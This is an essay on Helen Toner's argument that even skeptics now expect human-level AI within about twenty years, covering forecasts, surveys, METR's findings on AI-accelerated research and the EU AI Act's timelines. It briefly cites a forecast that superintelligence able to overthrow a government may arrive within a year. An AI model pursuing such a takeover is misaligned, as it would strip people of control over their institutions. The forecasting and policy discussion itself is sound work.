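# Helen Toner's argument that "long" timelines to advanced AI have become short

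## What Toner's essay argues

In April 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* that skeptics of near-term human-level AI now tend to expect it in ten or twenty years, a forecast that would have sounded alarmingly early a decade before. Toner concluded that the world has good reason to prepare now, whether the skeptics or the more excited forecasters are right.

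Toner works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank she helped set up in 2019. By her own account in Newsletterly's *Helen Toner*, she spent most of 2018 in Beijing studying the language and the Chinese AI sector, and before that was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that took an early interest in AI risk. She is best known for her time on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She joined the board in 2021 and left after it briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

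Toner published the essay on April 1, 2025, as the first post of her newsletter *Rising Tide* (2025). Its subtitle, "The prospect of reaching human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring", suggests that it is aimed at people who find a date in the 2030s reassuring.

### Timelines, and why Toner avoids "AGI"

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Nobody can name the year with confidence, so careful forecasters spread their probability over many years and report one or two figures from that distribution. The median is the year by which a forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of this to the year by which they see a 90% chance.

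In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Someone who hears only "2030" wouldn't know that he sees a one in ten chance of waiting more than two decades.

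Toner mostly writes "human-level AI" or "advanced AI" rather than the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because experts use "AGI" in such different ways that she thinks it confuses more than it clarifies. "Human-level" sounds even vaguer, but she counts that in its favor because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" and how anyone would measure it. She welcomes those questions as long as nobody uses them to deny that AI systems keep getting more capable. Toner (2024) was blunter about definitions in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, addressed to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. She said that what matters for making policy today, rather than a perfect definition, is that companies are spending billions of dollars on machines that can do a growing share of human tasks and that the effort seems to be working.

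This looseness is a problem for Toner's argument, which depends on comparing dates from different people. If one person is predicting when a system could do any remote office job, and another when a system could outthink every scientist alive, their dates aren't comparable. Ord accepts that difficulty but denies that it makes the terms useless. He compares forecasters to hikers walking toward a mountain whose upper slopes are in cloud. The hikers will never be able to tell at which step they entered the cloud, but it is still sensible for them to plan for it from the valley and to rope themselves together before they lose visibility. He concedes that the concept of AGI is much less useful close up, and by 2026 he already thought it debatable whether existing systems count as AGI.

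### The debate before ChatGPT

According to Toner, it used to be a bold claim, requiring strong evidence, that human-level AI might arrive at any time in the first half of this century. Her example is *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an Open Philanthropy post by Holden Karnofsky (2016), who was then running the foundation. Karnofsky wrote about "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He needed 8,500 words, by Toner's count, to defend even the modest claim that there was a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. The estimate had practical consequences because the foundation was planning to make AI risk a major priority that year.

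Two camps formed around claims like this one. People with "short timelines" said there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. They argued that preparing for it might take years or decades, so work should start at once. People with "long timelines" replied that they saw no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive in the next 30 years or so. They wanted attention on the problems that much simpler AI systems already posed, such as bias, surveillance and poor labor conditions. Some of them dismissed the worry about advanced AI as science fiction, while others thought it could wait.

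In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, an interview from around the time of the essay's launch, Toner told the host, Nathan Labenz, that when she entered the field she counted as having short timelines by the standards of the day. In the essay, however, she declines to say who was right and argues that reasonable people could take either side. Some thought an enormously consequential technology might be a couple of decades away and wanted to prepare, while others thought it wasn't coming and didn't want to waste the effort.

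### The argument in steps

Since then, the meanings of both labels have changed. Ord paraphrases Toner's account of the shift in his Forethought essay, and the ranges are roughly as follows.

| | "Short" timelines | "Long" timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT (released in late 2022) | 10 to 20 years | More than 30 years, if this century at all |
| By 2025 | About 1 to 5 years | 10 to 20 years |

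The range that once marked someone out as an alarmist now marks them out as a skeptic. From there Toner's argument needs only a little more. What follows is a reconstruction, with the unstated premise written out:

1. Before ChatGPT, both camps treated arrival within about two decades as close enough to make preparation sensible. They disagreed about whether AI would arrive that soon.
2. Today's doubters give dates that fall inside those two decades.
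3. So preparation makes sense now, whichever camp is right about the date.

Toner's argument is clever because it relies on the doubters' own timelines, so she doesn't have to show that anyone's three-year forecast is well founded. When she made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in 2024, she relied on the expectations of people inside the leading AI companies, many of whom thought human-level AI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. A senator could easily discount those expectations, since the companies have money to raise and, as Toner told the subcommittee, people in policy circles often treat talk of AGI as a marketing ploy. A date is much harder to dismiss as marketing when it comes from someone who thinks the companies are overselling.

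The premise about a shared standard is open to doubt. Toner attributes nearly all of the disagreement over whether to prepare to the date, which seems a fair description of how people usually argued. But the old doubters, who said that human-level AI was more than 30 years away and that preparing for it would be a waste, would not necessarily have agreed to prepare if they had expected it in 20 years. Some may have thought that useful work can't begin until the technology is nearly there, or that bias and surveillance deserved scarce attention more, whatever the date.

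The phrase "whichever camp is right" also needs qualifying. A doubter whose median estimate for human-level AI is twenty years away thinks it as likely as not to take longer, possibly much longer, so preparations made now could turn out to be early. The conclusion can only be that arrival within two decades is likely enough to justify the effort.

This framing strengthens the argument, because the old and new positions differ in probability as well as date. In 2016, Karnofsky defended a chance of a little over 10% that advanced AI would arrive within twenty years. Ord's example of a present-day forecaster with long timelines is the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which implies a 50% chance within about twenty years. The comparison is rough because the two men were forecasting somewhat different things, but it suggests that a prominent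 skeptic in 2025 thought arrival within twenty years several times more likely than Karnofsky had argued.

When someone linked to Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its claim about today's doubters drew the only substantive objection. A commenter wanted the essay to specify that long timelines have become short among the people Toner knows about in tech circles. The commenter reported that two months earlier, somebody had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and replied, "Not in our lifetimes." The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI systems well, but added that AI people might equally be underestimating physics.

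One room of physicists reacting to a question about their own jobs is decent evidence that some people still hold the old long-timelines position, though not much evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. A person who says "not in our lifetimes" hasn't moved into the ten-to-twenty-year range, and an argument that takes its date from the doubters gives that person no reason to prepare. How widely Toner's conclusion applies therefore depends on whether "doubters" means the critics who take part in public arguments about timelines or experts at large.

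### What Toner does not claim

Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she thinks advanced AI is likely enough to warrant a lot of thought and preparation, which she distinguished from thinking it very likely in the next three or five years. This is more or less the view she started with in the mid-2010s, though views in the field have since shifted. Her argument does not commit her to human-level AI being certain or only a few years off. She no longer thinks of herself as having short timelines, because the phrase has come to mean something like expecting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before 2030, and she is much more uncertain than that.

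Her other work from the same months fits this. In her May 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner (2025) treated how far current methods can go as an open question. She weighed the continuing gains from training models to reason against hallucinations, unreliability, weak memory and diminishing returns from training. She also left open how much AI can speed up its own development. Google had used its Gemini model to make training 1% faster, which saved millions of dollars but is far from a runaway process. In the Senate testimony, she said she did not know how long the world has to prepare for smarter-than-human AI or how hard it will be to control.

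Toner's argument for preparing assumes that advanced AI would bring huge change, but not that it would be a disaster. She told Labenz that she went into the field because major new technologies tend to remake society, often in both good and bad ways, and because she expected to live through such a change. She never took it as settled that AI would kill everyone.

### What preparation would involve

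In describing the old case for an early start, Toner gives examples of what its proponents wanted: research on AI safety, international consensus about which systems are too dangerous to build or deploy, and better security at the leading companies so that adversaries can't steal their most advanced systems. These belong to the short-timelines camp as she portrays it. For a program under her own name, the place to look is the 2024 testimony, where Toner asked Congress to:

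- require developers of high-stakes AI systems to disclose such things as their training data, their testing, their internal use of new models and any real-world incidents;
- fund safety research and the science of measuring what AI systems can do, through agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- support independent auditing, for example by requiring audits of some systems and creating a federal authority to license the auditors;
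- protect AI company employees who raise safety concerns that existing whistleblower law doesn't cover;
- make it easier for the government to hire technical experts;
- clarify who is liable when AI causes harm;
- lay the groundwork for stronger oversight that the government can bring in quickly or slowly, depending on how fast AI advances.

She pointed to "if-then commitments" as a way to provide the stronger oversight. Under these, a developer decides in advance which safeguards it will adopt if a model turns out to have a dangerous capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary versions. In the week of the essay's launch, she added the idea of an adaptation buffer to this list. This is the period between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability, which Toner wants society to use to build up its defenses against misuse.

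Most of the measures in the testimony would be useful even if human-level AI were forty years away. Toner told the senators that the same policies would help with harms from the less advanced systems already in use. This eases the old quarrel, since a person who cares mainly about bias and surveillance could also vote for audits and disclosure rules. Such a vote would therefore be weak evidence that the person accepted her argument about timelines. The case for an international agreement on systems that nobody has built yet would depend more on the forecast, but the testimony's list includes no such agreement.

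### Reception

The essay drew a modest response, mostly from people already concerned with AI safety. When counted in 2025, the post had 121 likes and 19 comments on Substack. It did better than the two other pieces Toner published the same week, but her June post on unresolved debates about AI drew 350 likes. Readers also linked to the essay on LessWrong, where people have long argued about AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, but it prompted little discussion on either forum.

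BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded an audio version of Toner's essay for its feed of course readings, so newcomers to the field now encounter her argument there. BlueDot's blurb says rapid AI progress has gone from a fringe prediction to "mainstream expert consensus", a much stronger claim than Toner's argument requires.

Writing for Forethought in 2026, Ord called the essay "great" and cited it as evidence that experts on all sides have been revising their forecasts in response to events. He went further than Toner by arguing that, because serious disagreement remains after these revisions, most people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines.

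## Do skeptics now expect human-level AI within two decades?

Toner takes her date from people who doubt that human-level AI is near, so her argument depends on how accurately she describes what they expect. By 2025, a few of the best-known skeptics had predicted human-level AI within twenty years. Others had said only how long it would take at a minimum, and many researchers had given no date.

### The dates doubters have given

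Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, is probably the most quoted of the doubters. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the wrong approach to human-level AI and has proposed a different design, in which a machine learns a model of the world and plans with it. In 2024 he said that reaching human-level AI this way would take "several years if not a decade", which suggests a date no later than about 2034. In another interview, though, he said it would take five to ten years "if everything goes great", which he said was almost certainly not going to happen. Elsewhere he said "at least a decade and probably much more". A decade therefore seems close to his best case, and his median could be 2040 or 2060; these remarks aren't enough to tell.

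LeCun still sounded cautious at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. Asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*. Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, so the remark doesn't contradict his earlier ones, but it doesn't sound like someone who expects human-level AI by the early 2030s.

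Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, fits Toner's description better. In September 2025 he gave a range of 2033 to 2040 for AGI, entirely within her two decades. Ege Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work, which Ord cited in his essay for Forethought, is 2045, right at the end of that period.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", expect progress to take much longer than two decades. Their forecast, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, is that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

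| Who, and when | Date given | Capability | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | "several years if not a decade" | Human-level AI | Loose estimate |
| LeCun, 2024 | "at least a decade and probably much more" | Human-level AI | Lower bound |
| Marcus, September 2025 | 2033 to 2040 | AGI | Range |
| Erdil, 2025 | 2045 | Full automation of remote work | Median |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | At least 50 years | AI that beats people in nearly all jobs | Lower bound |

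Only Erdil's figure is plainly a median. A lower bound such as "at least a decade" gives the earliest date a person considers plausible, not the date they expect, and is compatible with both 2036 and 2090. The table therefore shows less convergence than the numbers alone suggest. LeCun's remarks still give Toner's argument some support, because someone who names a decade as a minimum presumably sees a real chance of arrival in the decade after that, though he hasn't said how large a chance.

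Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also addresses a different question from the others. An AI system could match people across a wide range of tasks, which is all that Toner's loose term requires, and still do worse than them in many particular jobs. Their view fits poorly with the claim that long timelines have become short, but doesn't flatly contradict it.

### What researchers at large think

Some readers thought Toner had listened to the wrong people. One commenter on her post called it not very rigorous and cited a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, which the commenter took to imply longer timelines. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, used the same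 survey as evidence that most academics side with LeCun.

But the AAAI question was about method, not timing. A respondent who thinks that bigger versions of today's models will stall can still expect somebody to find a better approach soon, as several of the most prominent critics of language models do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, rejects pure scaling, yet in 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. He also said that it would not come through models built exactly like today's and might need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026), so he could have given the same answer as the AAAI's 76%.

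The reader's inference has some merit, because needing an invention nobody has made yet should push a forecast later on average. Some of the 76% surely had late dates in mind. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that matching human intelligence would take "a long time, if ever". But the survey can't show how many respondents agree with Kersting and how many with Hassabis.

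For dates, the standard source is an older survey. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues put questions to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about the same prospect in two ways:

- When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047.
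- When will every occupation be fully automatable, in the sense that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers? Here the forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Perhaps respondents who read "occupation" pictured nurses and judges, and those who read "task" pictured something smaller. Either way, the gap suggests that many of them had no settled date in mind and produced one in response to the wording. The typical AI researcher's answer to the first question was just outside Toner's twenty years when she wrote, and the answer to the second was far outside.

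A newer survey, from December 2024, covered over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent thought AI would not solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. This 28-year error is a reason to give the respondents' later dates less weight than their numbers and credentials would otherwise justify, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong about everything else.

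### Did only tech circles move?

The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who told the story of the laughing physicists wanted Toner to restrict her claim to people in tech circles. Self-selection makes that worry more serious. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research program on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If so, the views Toner hears most often come from people who chose their jobs partly because of their timelines.

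Nobody on the forum answered the commenter, but I think the best reply on Toner's behalf comes from the surveys that skeptics usually cite. Grace's group asked the same two questions in 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The respondents had published at conferences and came from around the world, and many were academics, so the shift extended well beyond the AI companies and their admirers. Their forecasts moved in the direction Toner describes, so the commenter can still object only to how far they had moved.

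That reply doesn't apply to the physicists, or to lawyers and civil servants, whose views may not have changed at all. A policymaker can infer from their laughter how hard it will be to make the case outside the field.

### How forecasts moved after April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published two days after Toner's essay, is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. It became the best-known statement of very short timelines, but for a while AI progress was slower than it had described. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress that had seemed reasonably likely that year had not happened. He measured progress by the time horizon used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work,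 that a model completes half the time. It was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of the year before, but it had not jumped to eight hours, as he had thought possible.

In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Around the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The scenario had put full coding automation in early 2027. Comparing the two dates exaggerates the change, because one is a median and the other a most likely year, but expectations of very rapid progress had clearly weakened.

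In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. By April, the median forecast for an automated coder had moved earlier, to mid-2028, partly because new models had kept to the faster trend, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had shortened again, but only slightly.

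METR later reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

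The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. AI also does best on well-defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

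Even so, the report changed some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

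The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been a moderate doubter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. METR's report was part of his evidence, but AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him more. AI had gone from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, mostly by attacking well-specified questions with great persistence and wide knowledge. He grants Ord's point that AI shows little sign of asking deep new questions of its own, but argues that AI companies don't need it to. They want training methods that measurably work, and searching for those resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at.

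The heads of Google DeepMind also shortened their timelines, or at least stated them more plainly. Hassabis had dropped his January estimate and now expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave the most extreme forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel summarizing Christiano's view as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

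Several of these revisions rely on the same METR report, which covers one company and has much of its evidence redacted. They therefore aren't independent, and half a dozen people changing their minds in a month is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some people were overreacting, although he thought the direction was right and the change overdue. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

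### Those who still doubt

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains the most useful skeptic because he gives numbers. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for the automation of remote work. If "full automation" also includes physical work, his timeline has shortened by more than five years.

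Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo is mainly about a feedback loop. If a company has a fixed stock of computing power, better AI could find ways to use it more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and the cycle might run long enough to fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Ord has similar doubts. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that coding may not be what holds research back, that AI has yet to show it can choose the right experiments or invent new architectures, and that even if it learned to, rising computing needs could flatten progress.

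Another objection comes from daily use. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI constantly at work and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agrees with much of this. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job, and he thinks it naive to suppose a system like GPT-6 could already automate white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being automated first and models overcoming that weakness afterwards.

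### Whose past forecasts did best

Todd has compiled a record of past errors that should help in choosing between these views. He compared the figures in an article he published in March 2025, and the formal forecasts he made that August for LEAP, a forecasting panel, with what had happened by October 2026. He also compared his forecasts with those of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events.

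| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
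| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results are relevant to the objection from the reader of Toner's essay, who had also appealed to the skepticism of expert forecasters. They are also relevant to the worry about tech circles, because the people closest to the companies had the more accurate picture over these eighteen months.

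Todd scored his own forecasts. By his count, three of the formal ones fell within his stated range, and the two misses both predicted slower progress than occurred. A larger limitation is that he could score only near-term outcomes such as test results and revenue, and nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI in 2045. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The results therefore weaken the case of skeptics like Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about jobs, less than the table might suggest.

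### How far the premise holds

In April 2025, Toner's premise was fair for some prominent critics but overstated for skeptics in general. LeCun's "decade" was closer to a minimum than an expectation. Erdil's median estimate was barely within twenty years. The typical AI researcher's estimate exceeded twenty years by two years or by most of a century, depending on the question asked.

The premise is considerably stronger in December 2026. Erdil, still a skeptic by the standards of the debate, has a median forecast fourteen years away and gives roughly a one in five chance that AI will outdo any human expert before 2029. Patel has shortened his forecast from most of a decade to at most four years. Even if METR's estimate turns out to be much too high and both men return to their forecasts from the start of the year, they will still be within Toner's range. The current views of the wider body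 of researchers are much less clear, since the December 2024 survey predates nearly all of these events. The public figures who expect a far longer wait, including Narayanan and Kapoor, have mostly given a minimum but no median.

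## Does a forecast of ten or twenty years make preparation urgent?

Even if most doubters now expect human-level AI within twenty years, the urgency of preparing depends on how that date compares with the lead time, which is how long a protective measure takes to work once someone starts on it. A government that could put every safeguard in place in six months would have no reason to begin two decades early. Toner's argument for a duty to prepare therefore also needs the premise, which the old short-timelines camp stated openly, that the necessary measures take years, perhaps decades.

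### Urgency without imminence

Opponents of AI regulation sometimes treat the case for it as depending entirely on a prediction that AGI is about to arrive. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". For MIT Technology Review, the journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and he introduced the results in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most of them said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year, but they were no less committed to their cause.

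Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence". He compares advanced AI to an asteroid. If astronomers announced that a large one would hit the Earth in several decades, nobody would suggest waiting until the year before to think about it. The comparison works because deflecting an asteroid would take a long time. If a single rocket could do it in a week, waiting would be sensible. Unlike the asteroid, AI has no known arrival date, and people dispute whether it would be a disaster. The comparison therefore shows only that a distant date is a poor reason for inaction when the remedy is slow.

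Toner told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, "we should have a lot of people working on this". The long-timelines camp used to set its threshold at about 30 years, so its forecasts did not need to shorten as much as they have to justify that work. Paying people to study a problem also costs far less than restricting what companies may build, so a smaller chance of early arrival is enough to warrant it.

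### How long the measures take

The European Union's AI Act is an example with known dates. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
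|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3¼ |
| The first bans apply | February 2025 | 3¾ |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4¼ |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5¼ |
| All rules for high-risk systems apply | August 2028 (planned) | 7¼ |

The EU therefore took more than five years to turn a finished proposal into enforceable rules for the companies building the most advanced models, not counting the time spent drafting the proposal. The duties are fairly basic. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human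 control.

The lead time includes technical work as well as passing a law, and the high-risk rules are taking longer partly because that work fell behind. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards that companies could follow to comply, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, after the EU had postponed the rules.

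The AI Act is one law in a union of 27 countries, so it can't establish how long preparation takes in general. A president can issue an executive order in a day, while international measures probably take longer than the AI Act did. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the nonprofit Evitable, thinks international coordination on AI would need decades. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is a precedent for that estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that it required a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy. They oppose a similar regime for AI, so they have no interest in arguing for an early start on one.

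Krueger's estimate creates a difficulty for him, because he argued in a 2026 episode of the podcast For Humanity that the world has less than five years to change course. If coordination takes decades and only five years remain, starting today is too late, and his short timeline becomes a reason to give up on coordination. His two views are consistent only if governments can move much faster under pressure than they usually do, or if a partial agreement would still be worth having. Both seem plausible, but the same difficulty applies to any slow measure, so a shorter forecast doesn't always make such a measure more urgent.

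### A worked example

A simple model shows why. Suppose a measure takes L years to put in place, and that it succeeds if it is ready when human-level AI arrives and otherwise fails. If work starts now, the measure succeeds as long as arrival is more than L years away. If work starts D years late, arrival has to be more than L + D years away. So the delay changes the outcome only if AI arrives between those two points:

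cost of delay = probability that arrival falls between L and L + D years from now

If AI arrives before that window, the measure would have been too late anyway. If AI arrives after it, there was time to spare.

The table applies this to two invented forecasters and a delay of five years. Forecaster A has short timelines. Forecaster B has a median of about 18 years, which makes B a skeptic by the standards of 2025. Each row covers five years, the same length as the delay, so the percentage in a row is also how much the delay would lower the chance that a measure with the lead time in the last column is ready before advanced AI arrives.

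| Arrival, in years from now | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Lead time of the measure that a five-year delay would spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 50% | 5% | None (works at once) |
| 5 to 10 | 20% | 15% | 5 years |
| 10 to 15 | 10% | 20% | 10 years |
| 15 to 20 | 5% | 15% | 15 years |
| Later | 15% | 45% | |

For a measure that works at once, waiting five years lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points on A's forecast and by 5 on B's. For a measure that takes ten years, the same delay lowers it by 10 points on A's forecast and 20 on B's, so B, the doubter, has twice as much reason to start today. Even with an immediate start, A gives the ten-year measure only a 30% chance of success, because A thinks AI will probably arrive before it is ready, while B gives it 80%. For a measure that takes five years, roughly the time the AI Act took to apply to the makers of advanced models,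 the two forecasters have similar reasons to hurry.

These figures are illustrative. The model leaves out the benefits of half-finished measures and assumes that nobody can speed up the work once AI looks close. It also doesn't show that any particular measure is worth taking, since a 20-point gain in the chance of being ready doesn't justify a measure that does little good or causes serious harm.

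The result also doesn't apply to every doubter. For someone who sees only a 5% chance of human-level AI in the next twenty years, spread evenly over that period, waiting five years to start preparing would raise the chance of being too late by little more than one percentage point, even for a measure that takes fifteen years. The physicists who laughed at the idea of AI replacing them presumably hold a view like this.

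### Would waiting bring better rules?

B's 20 points are the downside of waiting, and critics of early regulation think it can be worth accepting, because early rules may fit the wrong technology. The AI Act is good evidence for this. The Commission's 2021 proposal divided AI systems by level of risk, and the EU's Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendment, which the EU presented as a simplification, was more cosmetic than real and mainly gained time.

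The same history also supports starting early. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the EU was already negotiating a bill, and legislators could add a chapter to it. If they had started from scratch that month and taken as long as they actually did, the Commission would have received its powers over these models in early 2028. By waiting, they might have written a better law, and perhaps done so in less time, so this comparison is only a rough guide to what the early start gained.

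Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, made in May 2026, is mainly to restrictions. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it:

- acts on harms that people anticipate rather than harms anyone has demonstrated;
- restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools somebody else might misuse;
- bypasses the normal process of governing, for example through emergency declarations.

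An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They would rather build resilience, meaning defenses spread across society.

This is a good argument against drastic measures, but it doesn't justify waiting, because waiting could make such measures more likely. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that governments which fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures later, which would be more burdensome and less effective.

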